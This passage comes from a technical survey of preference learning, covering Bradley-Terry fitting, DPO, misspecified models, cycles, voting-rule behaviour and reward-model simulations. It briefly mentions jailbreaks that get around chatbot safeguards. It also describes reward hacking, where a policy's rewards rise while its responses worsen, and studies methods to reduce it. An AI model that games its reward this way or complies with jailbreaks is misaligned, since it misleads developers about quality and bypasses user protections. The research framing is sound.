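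The guarantees carry over exactly to DPO in one idealised case, where the policies have the form π_ref e^(θ·z/β), normalised for each prompt. The implied reward is then θ·z plus a constant that depends on the prompt, so the DPO loss is identical to the loss for a linear reward model, and Zhu and colleagues' bound on |Δ|_Q applies unchanged. The fitted policy is also the one that Wu and colleagues' greedy method produces from a fixed dataset, so it has their rate of 1/ε if the rewards are bounded and the data cover the starting model.

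Pessimism does not carry over to DPO, which makes no correction for uncertainty. Wei and colleagues study a version of DPO that also keeps the average of some cost, such as harmfulness, below a limit. They prove that it has the same solutions as fitting separate reward and cost models and then optimising a policy. Without pessimism, their error bound contains coverage terms for both the best policy and the policies that training produces, whereas the pessimistic method needs only the term for the best policy. Their bound also gives each prompt-response pair its own feature, so d is astronomically large for a language model. It also contains the factor 1/s'(2R), where rewards lie between −R and R.

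The coverage requirement is one reason DPO and reinforcement learning can give different results from the same comparisons. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a theorem by Song and colleagues that methods such as DPO need data that cover every policy they might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best one. Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy and penalises drift from the starting model wherever it occurs. DPO evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset, which allows likelihood displacement. In the idealised case, bounded rewards limit this displacement by keeping every policy's probabilities within a fixed factor of the starting model's, but a large neural network has no such limit.

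Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the current model. The penalty requires no new human labels because it depends only on the probabilities that the current and reference models assign to each response.

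## What is estimated when the model is wrong

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that the comparisons follow the model. If no list of utilities matches the true win rates, fitting the model still produces a list, and the estimates converge to a definite limit as the amount of data grows. That limit depends on which pairs people compared as well as on what they prefer.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

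Let p_ij be the true probability that i beats j, and w_ij the share of comparisons that went to that pair. If the answers are independent, the loss divided by n tends to a constant plus

Σ w_ij KL(p_ij, s(u_i − u_j)),

summed over pairs, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coin tosses with these probabilities. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to the utilities whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for reward models too, where the search covers whatever reward functions the network can represent.

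Call the limit u°. When each item has its own utility, the zero-gradient condition becomes

Σ_j w_ij s(u°_i − u°_j) = Σ_j w_ij p_ij for every item i.

The fit gets each item's total wins right, even if it gets every individual win rate wrong.

The earlier argument about noise and curvature still works with u° in place of u*. If the study fixes the number of comparisons per pair in advance, the gradient at u° is zero on average and each answer's variance is at most 1/4, so û approaches u° at the usual rate. More data make the estimate more precise, but it is an estimate of u° rather than u*. The usual error bars also need correcting, because they are based on the variance of each answer at the fitted win rate instead of the true one.

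Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data altered so that no Bradley-Terry model fit it, but the closest model stayed the same. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical distance between the learned rewards and those of the closest model fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted win rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 on the unaltered data.

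### When an exact fit exists

For a given prompt, let P(y, y') be the share of the data in which response y beats y'. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model reproduces the win rates exactly if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(y, y') / P(y', y) = h(y) / h(y')

for every compared pair. The reward is then log h. Put another way, the log-odds of the win rates must add up to zero around every loop of compared pairs.

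This condition holds, for example, when the chosen response is drawn from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one is drawn independently from a distribution p₋. The reward is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Developers can do this with one generator for good responses and another for bad ones, but the reward then describes the two generators rather than anyone's judgement. Conversely, any win rates that a Bradley-Terry model can represent can also arise from some such pair of distributions.

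Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking for this independence and warn about datasets in which someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one. A failed check is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, because the model requires only the condition on the ratios. With only two responses, for example, the winner determines the loser, so the two are as dependent as possible, yet Bradley-Terry fits any win rate between them.

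They also bound the error when the model is right. Their *connectivity degree* compares how much two candidate reward functions differ on the pairs in the data with how much they differ on the test responses, and takes the worst case. When each item has its own utility, it reduces to the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph. The bound on the squared error shrinks like 1/√n for typical classes of reward functions, more slowly than the d/n of the earlier theorems. But it covers neural networks as well as linear models.

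On real data, connectivity helped predict accuracy but was far from decisive. Reward models were trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and all tested on UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy. The dataset with the highest connectivity, SHP, gave 78%, and two safety-focused datasets with much lower connectivity gave 74% and 75%.

### Cycles

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. The table shows what the fit converges to under three ways of dividing the comparisons among the three pairs.

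| A–B | B–C | A–C | Utility of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | +0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | −0.36 | 0 | +0.36 |

In the first row, A wins 73 of its 110 comparisons, most of which are against B, and ranks first. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. In the last row, A wins only 37 of 110 and ranks last. Preferences are the same in both rows, so the winner can depend on how often each pair is compared. Collecting more answers in the same proportions doesn't fix this.

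Cycles can arise even when every individual's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank the items A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Laboratory tests are needed to find out whether individuals also choose in cycles.

One remedy is to define the target so that it does not depend on the counts. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does this by fitting utility gaps to the log-odds of every pair by unweighted least squares. In the cyclic example, this gives all three items a utility of zero under any of the designs. This method requires estimating the win rate for every pair and keeping those estimates away from 0% and 100%, where the log-odds are infinite.

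Even when every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true probabilities depends on the measure of distance. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time and C 90% of the time, while A beats C 99.9% of the time. Maximum likelihood ranks B first, because B wins 75% of its comparisons and A wins about 70%. Least squares on the log-odds ranks A first, because A's 99.9% win rate against C corresponds to log-odds of 6.9.

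### What disagreement means

An even split between two responses can arise because everyone is guessing, because two camps hold firm and opposite views, or because everyone would have called it a tie if the form had allowed it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe each question with three numbers:

- μ is the average answer, with answers coded as +1, −1 and 0 for "neither".
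- τ is the variance between people in their own average answers, so it measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that would be "neither".

They assume that people who are forced to choose toss a fair coin when they would rather say "neither". Anonymous forced choices then determine μ, but limit τ and α only through μ. For a 70–30 split, μ is 0.4, α can range from 0 to 0.6, and τ from 0 to 0.84 − α.

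Two changes to the form resolve this. Adding a "neither" button lets us estimate α, and asking the same person the same question twice lets us estimate τ. The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer, equals τ/2. People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, which inflates the estimate of τ.

For one question, the theorem's guarantee requires about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with the button to decide with 95% confidence whether τ and α lie above or below chosen thresholds when each is 0.1 away. Simulations by Saravanan and colleagues needed only 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds, for values at least 0.13 from the thresholds.

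### Why pairs cannot identify types of annotator

The problem persists when rewards depend on features and the data cover many questions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider annotators with linear rewards θ·z who each answer one question. If half have weights θ and half have −θ, every pair splits evenly because s(t) + s(−t) = 1, as it would if nobody had preferences. By the same calculation, a 60–40 split between θ and −θ produces the same choice probabilities as a population in which 20% have weights θ and 80% choose at random.

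Pairwise comparisons can still identify some mixtures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if there are exactly two types, each following Bradley-Terry, and at least five items, the pairwise win rates determine both lists of utilities except in special cases that have probability zero. The threshold of five is plausible because, with d items, two types and their shares require 2d − 1 numbers, and there are d(d − 1)/2 win rates. Four items therefore give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, and five items give 10 for 9. Exactly opposite types are among the exceptions. The theorem assumes that the win rates are known exactly, and estimating the utilities may require enormous samples when the population is close to an exception.

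Asking people to choose among three responses works for a much wider range of populations. Suppose one camp gives three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and an equally large camp gives them −2, 0 and 2. All three pairs split evenly, but only 12% of people pick the middle response from the full set, compared with a third if nobody had a preference. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from economics that such choices identify the whole distribution of θ if:

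- the features vary freely in a region around zero;
- people's weights are unrelated to the responses they see;
- the distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails.

MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* describes a proof by MIT researchers that pairwise comparisons contain no information about how people's utilities for different options are correlated. Rankings of three options do contain this information when they come from large numbers of people.

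The alternative is to collect more answers per person. Identifying one person's θ takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, which means thousands for a typical reward model. But *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that two answers from each person are enough if the goal is only to estimate how much reward gaps vary across people, which standard estimators can't do from anonymous data. That estimate allows an approximate correction to DPO.

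### A pooled fit as an election

When developers pool everyone's answers, the fit acts as a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if all pairs are equally common and each item has its own utility, a fit with a ridge penalty ranks items by *Borda count*, which is an item's average probability of beating the others. The gradient condition gives a quick proof. For some constant c' > 0, and with each item counted as tying with itself, it says that

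Σ_j s(u_i − u_j) + c'u_i = Σ_j p_ij.

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of u_i for every item, so a higher total on the right means a higher utility.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%. Fitted without a penalty, the utilities are +0.31 for A, +0.62 for B and −0.93 for C. Yet most annotators like A best, and A is the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other head to head. If C is removed, A comes first. A's supporters could also make A win by falsely ranking C above B.

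*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that such failures make the training loss a political choice, and describes losses built to follow a chosen voting rule. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect data. The effect of C therefore matters in practice, because the weak responses that happen to be in the dataset can determine which good response wins.

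Siththaranjan and colleagues have a different worry, that the fit ignores how much each person cares. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training follows the majority and removes information that a minority badly needs. No rule can fully satisfy both this complaint and the previous one. There is some case for Borda count in the three-response example, because B is everyone's first or second choice.

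### Noise of a different shape

The logistic curve is itself an assumption. In Sun and colleagues' account, each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the biases were normally distributed, the result would be Thurstone's model, and the estimates would rarely change much. If the true curve has some other shape, the errors can be larger.

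Suppose A, B, C and D have utilities 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and people reliably notice only large differences. The better item wins 55% of the time at a gap of 0.5, 60% at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 1.5. If people compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D, the Bradley-Terry model fits gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 2.94. This puts A 0.81 above D and B 2.94 above D, so the model predicts that B beats A 89% of the time, when A actually beats B 55% of the time. The model matches all three observed win rates exactly, so no test on these data could reveal the mistake.

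Comparing all pairs equally often prevents the reversal. If the chance of winning rises with the utility gap, the better of two items is more likely to beat any given opponent, so it has the higher Borda count whatever the shape of the curve. The sizes of the fitted gaps can still be wrong.

### Keeping only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that choosing the best response requires only the right ranking, not correct win probabilities. They call a reward model *order-consistent* if it ranks responses as the true reward does. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is one way to pursue order consistency. Another is to train a classifier on single responses, each labelled as a winner or a loser, and use its log-odds as the reward. Any standard classifier can be used, including decision trees, and the training data need not be in pairs.

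The conditions for Sun and colleagues' guarantee are strict. With its two tolerances set at 0.05, the model must agree with the annotators' labels 99.75% of the time. The model is then guaranteed to order correctly at least 75% of pairs, minus the share of pairs on which annotators are right less than 97.3% of the time. But Sun and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed rewards, annotators are right only 67% to 84% of the time, depending on how much the rewards vary and how well annotators can tell them apart.

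The classifier also does not correct for the strength of opponents. It estimates how often a response wins against the opponents it happened to meet, so Zermelo's objection to counting wins applies here as well. In the example with four items, the classifier too would rank B above A.

The order of the rewards is enough for picking the best of several responses to one prompt, but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This training multiplies each response's probability by e^(η × reward), so stretching some reward gaps and shrinking others changes the trained model even if the order stays the same.

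### Assuming only stochastic transitivity

A weaker assumption is that the win rates are consistent with some order, without any formula connecting them to utilities. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three versions. Suppose i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time. Then i must beat k

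- at least as often as the larger of those two rates (*strong* stochastic transitivity);
- at least as often as the smaller (*moderate*);
- at least half the time (*weak*).

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model both satisfy the strong version, as does the example in which people notice only large gaps.

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that estimating the table of win probabilities without the Bradley-Terry formula takes surprisingly little extra data, because the error shrinks at the same rate. However, there is no convex loss to minimise, and the best estimator is hard to compute. A simple method based on singular values converges to the true probabilities, but more slowly than the best estimator, and the fast methods that match the best estimator's rate work only for some subclasses of these models. This approach estimates a probability for each pair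 instead of a utility for each item, so it offers no direct way to score a new response.

Strong stochastic transitivity allows for an unknown noise curve, but it too fails when two groups disagree in ordinary ways. In the 60–40 example, A beats B 60% of the time and B always beats C, so the assumption requires A to beat C every time. A beats C only 60% of the time.

### Seeking a policy that wins head to head

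Any model that turns utility gaps into win probabilities rules out preference cycles, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) drops utilities and starts from a preference model, which estimates the probability that a random person prefers one response to a prompt over another. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

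In the 70% cycle, the equilibrium is to choose A, B and C a third of the time each. Once the win rates are known, the equilibrium doesn't depend on how often people compared each pair. In the 60–40 example, the equilibrium is to choose A, the Condorcet winner, every time. But Nash learning does not protect minorities. With two responses and a 51–49 split, the equilibrium is to give the majority's choice every time, as a policy that only maximises a pooled reward also does.

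The equilibrium is also harder to compute. Many algorithms for such games circle it, and only the average of all the policies along the way converges. Using that average with a language model would mean storing and running every past version. Other methods require solving a separate optimisation problem at each step, which developers can do only approximately.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) avoids both problems by taking a trial step, measuring the gradient there, and using that gradient to take the real step from the starting point. With a KL penalty of weight β and step size η, the error of the latest policy shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηβ per step. Without the penalty, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps, compared with 1/ε² for older methods. Noise in the estimated preferences leaves a permanent error proportional to its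 variance. The proof covers policies with a separate parameter for each response, so it is only a guide for neural networks.

A preference model without further structure also needs more data. For 1,000 responses, it has to learn 499,500 win rates, whereas Bradley-Terry has to learn 999 utility gaps. The preference model also doesn't give developers a score they can inspect or reuse.

### Adding cycles or types of annotator

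Okahara and colleagues keep the utilities and add a term for cycles. Any table of log-odds splits uniquely into utility gaps and a purely cyclic part, a result known as the *Hodge decomposition*. In the 70% cycle, the utility gaps are zero and the cyclic part is 0.85 on each pair. In the earlier example with three items and thirty comparisons, the log-odds around the loop sum to −0.50, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the mismatch could easily be chance.

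The loops add (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 parameters, which is 36 for 10 items and 498,501 for 1,000. Together with the utilities, they can reproduce any win rates, so the model relies on a prior that pulls most loops towards zero. Fitting it also requires a sampling algorithm instead of a single minimisation. The model gives the probability that a consistent ranking exists. If none does, it gives groups of items that can be ordered from the data and the individual pairs with a clear winner.

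Chidambaram and colleagues extend DPO to account for different types of annotator. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and retraining one model per type with those probabilities as weights. Someone has to choose the number of types, and the result depends on the starting point.

They tested it on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one answer per annotator. Choices among three options gave 58% accuracy for both opposites, against 52% and 55% with pairs. Models that knew each annotator's type reached 76% and 77%, so the preferences were far from fully learned in practice, even though they were identifiable in theory. In a second test, with simulated annotators from four countries who gave 32 answers each, average accuracy was 73.5%, against 73.0% for a single model. Fairness improved more: after they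 merged the models into one policy, the worst-off country's loss relative to its own best model was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a simpler method, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each response. They trained it on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The spread showed where the two goals conflicted, and penalising it made the model much less likely to prefer responses that complied with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. But anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine how much raters persistently disagree, so the estimated spread depends partly on the form of distribution the researchers assume.

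### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

One can accept that the Bradley-Terry model is false and still prefer it for prediction. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that real games violate the model, in part because players' strengths change. Yet Elo and similar methods predicted the next result better than more complex methods in chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and the board game Renju.

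A Bradley-Terry model has one number per player, so it can use all of a player's games to estimate that player's win rate against each opponent, and this often matters more than the model's bias. As a rough calculation, suppose that in a large tournament the better player in each pair wins 70% of the time, while the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 50%. The squared error of the fit is about 0.04. Estimating each pair's win rate from its own m games has an expected squared error of 0.21/m, which is larger unless the pair has played more than five games. Most pairs in large datasets have played far fewer.

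The evidence from games comes from matches drawn in much the same way as those used to fit the model, and the closest Bradley-Terry model is by definition the one that predicts such matches best. This evidence is less reassuring for a trained language model, which may tend to produce responses that people rarely compared.

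## Simulations and controlled experiments

A person's true utilities can't be observed, so data from people cannot show how far a fitted utility is from the true one. In a simulation, researchers choose the true utilities, generate answers from them and measure the error directly. Simulations can show how large the constants in a theorem are and when its approximations become accurate, but not whether people answer the way the model assumes, because the simulated answers follow the model by construction.

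### Density, answer levels and the penalty

Fageot and colleagues tested their Generalized Bradley-Terry models on 500 items with utilities drawn from a standard normal distribution. Simulated people answered on a continuous slider, following the uniform root law. They measured error as the squared distance between the fitted and true utility vectors, divided by the squared length of the true vector. They ran every test with ten random seeds.

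The error dropped steeply as they increased the share of pairs that people compared, as the theory for ordinary comparisons would suggest. They did not test whether it fell at a particular rate, and they left open the theory of the error for graded answers.

They then fixed the share of pairs compared at a fifth, about 25,000 comparisons, and fitted models that allow only K evenly spaced answers. The error fell as K rose, then levelled off at the continuous model's error. Tournesol's 21 levels are a compromise between detailed answers and a manageable number of options.

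Part of this improvement may come from scaling rather than from added information. Suppose the simulation sorts the slider answers into K equal intervals. The K-level model places the outermost answers at exactly −1 and +1 instead of in the middle of their intervals, so with enough data it recovers the true utilities multiplied by (K − 1)/K. This alone produces an error of 1/K², which is 0.25 for two levels, 0.04 for five and 0.002 for 21. Losing information has a smaller effect. For this design, the Fisher information predicts an error of about 0.04 with the slider and 0.055 with correctly scaled yes-or-no answers. If the simulation sorted answers this way, most of the apparent harm from having only two levels is a scaling error that a single multiplication would correct.

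A light ridge penalty gave a slightly lower error than no penalty. Fageot and colleagues leave open whether the best prior variance equals the variance of the true utilities. The earlier calculation of the best c suggests that the two are roughly equal if the loss counts each answer once. The formula used by Fageot and colleagues counts each answer twice, which would halve the best prior variance.

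### Predicted and measured errors on irregular graphs

Han and colleagues tested the two theorems from October 2026 more directly. They fixed a comparison graph and the true utilities, simulated the answers 1,000 times and averaged the errors. In one design, they used between 2,048 and 16,384 items with utilities spread over a range of 3, and compared each randomly chosen pair once. An item was compared with about 34 others in the smallest graph and 96 in the largest.

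The error in the worst pair fell by 43%, from 4.08 to 2.31. Over the same range, the resistance term in their bound falls by 33% and the connectivity term by 43%, so the predicted rate is about right. But an error of 2.31 is still most of the range of the true utilities. Getting every gap right at once is hard with 134 million pairs. The theory is much more useful for ordinary pairs. Among 500 pairs chosen at random, the average error rose in line with the square root of the effective resistance, and 95% intervals contained the true gap about 95% of the time.

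Han and colleagues then gave 20 of 8,192 items many more opponents. As the chance that one of these items was compared with any given other item rose from 0.8% to 80%, the average error in the estimated gaps among the 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039. But the 95% intervals for those gaps contained the true gap much less often, while the intervals for other items stayed accurate. The bias described earlier probably caused this, because most of the 20 items' thousands of opponents still had few comparisons.

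They also measured this bias in the design that compares each of two items with all the others and makes no other comparisons. With 2,048 items, the theory predicts that bias makes up most of the error below about 200 comparisons per pair, and that random error makes up most of it above that number. The measured errors followed the predicted curve in both ranges.

For a more realistic graph, Han and colleagues used men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, with 124,005 matches among 1,076 players who each played between 21 and 1,503 times. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the real results, treated the fitted utilities as the truth and simulated every match again. For nine pairs of players, four of which had never met, the 95% intervals contained the true utility gap in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations. The part of the error that the connectivity term bounds was at most about a tenth of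 the standard error, far smaller than the term suggests. Ordinary error bars therefore seem safe on a graph like this if the model holds.

Yang and Ma tested whether the largest error among the items depends on the comparison graph through its algebraic connectivity λ. They simulated 64 items in three designs, which compared every pair, only pairs from different groups of 16, or only pairs from different halves. The designs had different errors with the same number of comparisons per pair, but their error curves coincided when plotted against λ and fell like 1/√λ, as predicted.

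This evidence is weaker than it looks, because λ is almost equal to the number of comparisons per item in all three designs. With one comparison per pair, λ is 64, 48 and 32, and each item has 63, 48 and 32 comparisons, respectively. Plotting the errors against the number of comparisons per item would have lined up the curves almost as well. The replay of LMArena votes does separate the effect of λ from that of the number of comparisons, because every model had 110 comparisons in both designs, but its results could be checked only against another fit.

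In another simulation, Yang and Ma started from a sparse random graph and added every missing pair among the bottom third of the items. The worst error fell for both maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality, and a reweighted method did about as well as those two. They chose the extra pairs using the true ranking, not earlier answers, so the simulation does not test their guarantee against an adversary who sees the answers first.

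### Mixing comparisons with ratings

In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot and colleagues simulated 100 items and divided a fixed budget of effort between ratings and comparisons. In the basic version, utilities were normally distributed, people answered on sliders, and a rating took as much effort as a comparison. Mixing the two brought no benefit. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split gave almost the same correlation with the true utilities at budgets from 10 to 100,000, though comparisons alone did slightly better. Fitting the model with a Gaussian root law instead of the true uniform one made little difference.

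Mixing helped once they changed the setting in several ways:

- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
- The true utilities came from a Cauchy distribution, which produces a few extreme values.
- People rated items first, and the later comparisons concentrated on items that had rated well. The chance of choosing a pair was proportional to e raised to the sum of the two estimated utilities.
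- The measure of accuracy was a weighted correlation, in which an item with true utility u had weight e^u.

Mixing ratings and comparisons helped most clearly when the budget was 100,000, answers were yes-or-no, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, and the items fell into five known clusters. The weighted correlation was about 0.6 with ratings or comparisons alone and over 0.9 with a mix. It stayed close to 0.9 whether comparisons took 10% or 90% of the budget. The practical advice is to spend at least 10% of the budget on each.

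That advice rests on an unusual case. With 10% of the budget spent on comparisons, there are 900 ratings for each item, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that one person could not realistically give even several independent ratings of the same item. The result also depends almost entirely on one or two items. Among 100 Cauchy utilities, the best typically leads the second best by about 20, so the accuracy measure gives it hundreds of millions of times the weight. Using cheap ratings to find good candidates and comparisons to separate them is sensible, but these simulations are a poor guide to how much it would improve accuracy.

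### Bradley-Terry against classifiers

Nobody can write down a true utility for every possible text, so simulations of reward models need a substitute. Researchers treat the scores of an existing reward model, called the *gold* model, as the truth. This makes error measurable, but the gold model was itself fitted to earlier judgements. If it scores long answers too highly, a new reward model that copies this bias will look more accurate.

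Sun and colleagues used gold models in more than 12,000 training runs. Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning, wrote the responses to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. The runs also covered three ways of choosing responses, six levels of label noise, four dataset sizes, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds. A simulated annotator picked the response with the higher gold score with probability s(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two gold scores and a larger β means a more reliable annotator.

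One kind of reward model was a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two were the classifiers described earlier, one a neural network and the other based on decision trees, which label single responses as winners or losers. To test each reward model, Sun and colleagues had it pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt and measured how much the gold score improved.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models. With β = 1, they did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. With 40,000 comparisons and label error rates from 5% to 38%, Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

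This result is surprising because the simulated answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a false model of the annotators cannot explain it. A plausible explanation is that labelling single responses is a simpler task, which gives steadier estimates when labels are noisy. Counting wins can likewise rank items well when opponents are chosen at random. But the experiments do not isolate the cause. They also use a small model on top of fixed embeddings, so they do not show that a classifier would beat Bradley-Terry if developers trained the whole language model.

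Sun and colleagues got substantially better reward models by comparing responses to different prompts than by comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to a prompt had similar gold scores, where same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. It shrank when they paired the best and worst of ten responses. Random pairs were about as similar in quality as deliberately matched ones, so the problem is probably common in practice.

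The test involved choosing among responses to a single prompt, so the gain cannot come only from learning which prompts get high scores. But the simulated annotator was equally reliable across prompts, and a gold model cannot show whether people would be.

### Changing the loss

Some developers subtract a *margin* m from the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so that the loss for one comparison becomes log(1 + e^(−(gap − m))). The reward model must then produce a larger gap to reach the same loss. The margin also changes what the rewards mean. If one response beats another 70% of the time, a fixed margin of 1 raises the fitted gap from 0.85 to 1.43.

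A fixed margin treats weak and strong preferences alike. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger. The model's current gap for the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one. They tested this with DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, using UltraFeedback and six random seeds. They inferred the strength of each preference from UltraFeedback's AI-generated scores and evaluated the responses with a reward model trained on the same dataset.

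| Margin | Accuracy on held-out labels | Win rate against DPO without a margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | (baseline) |
| Fixed at 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Taken from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Inferred, preferences paired at random | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Inferred, every preference used equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The version that best predicted the labels did not produce the best responses. Its accuracy gain of almost nine points remained when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the information about strength with random labels, so the gain seems to come from how often weak preferences appeared in training rather than from information about which preferences were strong. The difference between win rates of 61.3% and 62.4% is inconclusive because the error ranges overlap.

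The inferred margin did better on a smaller dataset of 5,000 comparisons, in which GPT-4.1 directly judged which preferences were stronger. Its win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margins taken from the scores, though its accuracy was about the same as without a margin. AI systems provided all the labels and judged all the results, so it is still unknown whether people can tell which of two preferences is stronger.

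*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Training raises the probability that the chosen response has a higher rating than the rejected one. With the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered results on every benchmark, by 1.1% to 2.1%.

A role-play test with a 7-billion-parameter model included a stronger baseline, Bradley-Terry with a margin. The score averages four measures of how well the reward model separates good responses from bad ones.

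| Reward model | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal, with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Most of the ordinal model's advantage disappears when the baseline has a margin. With 500 test questions, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful. The larger gain came from labels that marked responses as good, normal or bad. These labels contain information about the overall level of the rewards, which comparisons cannot determine.

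Attribute scores are another source of extra information. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network to output both an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward and scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, with the attribute scores fitted by least squares. They aim to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a policy's rewards keep rising while its responses stop improving or get worse.

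They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models on one collection of comparisons, tested them on prompts from another, and scored the resulting responses with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. One test used reinforcement learning, and the other picked the best of up to 405 responses. Training the outputs jointly beat ordinary Bradley-Terry and two published remedies for reward hacking in both tests. The jointly trained model worked about as well when they used only its Bradley-Terry output to choose responses.

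The benefit of joint training seems to come partly from sharing the network, not only from the extra information. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry model and an attribute model separately on the same kinds of data and averaged their scores. This combination did worse than Bradley-Terry alone at picking the best of several responses. Joint training also improved the attribute scores, and a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline trained on the same attribute data.

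### Repeated choices by the same person

Experiments on people can test whether any list of utilities could explain their choices, although they cannot measure the error in a utility. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky asked students to choose between pairs drawn from five gambles. From the first gamble to the last, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Pictures of spinning wheels showed the chances, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. Tversky selected eight students from a group of 18 because their choices in a preliminary session suggested that they might choose in cycles. Each of the eight faced every pair 20 times.

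Most of the participants tended to choose the gamble with the bigger prize when the two gambles were next to each other in the range, but the one with the better chance of winning when they were at opposite ends. Anyone who reliably chooses this way violates even weak stochastic transitivity, so no Bradley-Terry utilities can reproduce their choices.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged the usual interpretation in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person might have a consistent ranking at every moment but change it between trials, and the totals could then form a cycle. If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, the choice rates for any three options must satisfy

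P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Changing rankings can explain a cycle in which each option beats the next two thirds of the time, which gives exactly 1, but not the 70% cycle discussed earlier, which gives 1.1. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the datasets were compatible with consistent rankings.

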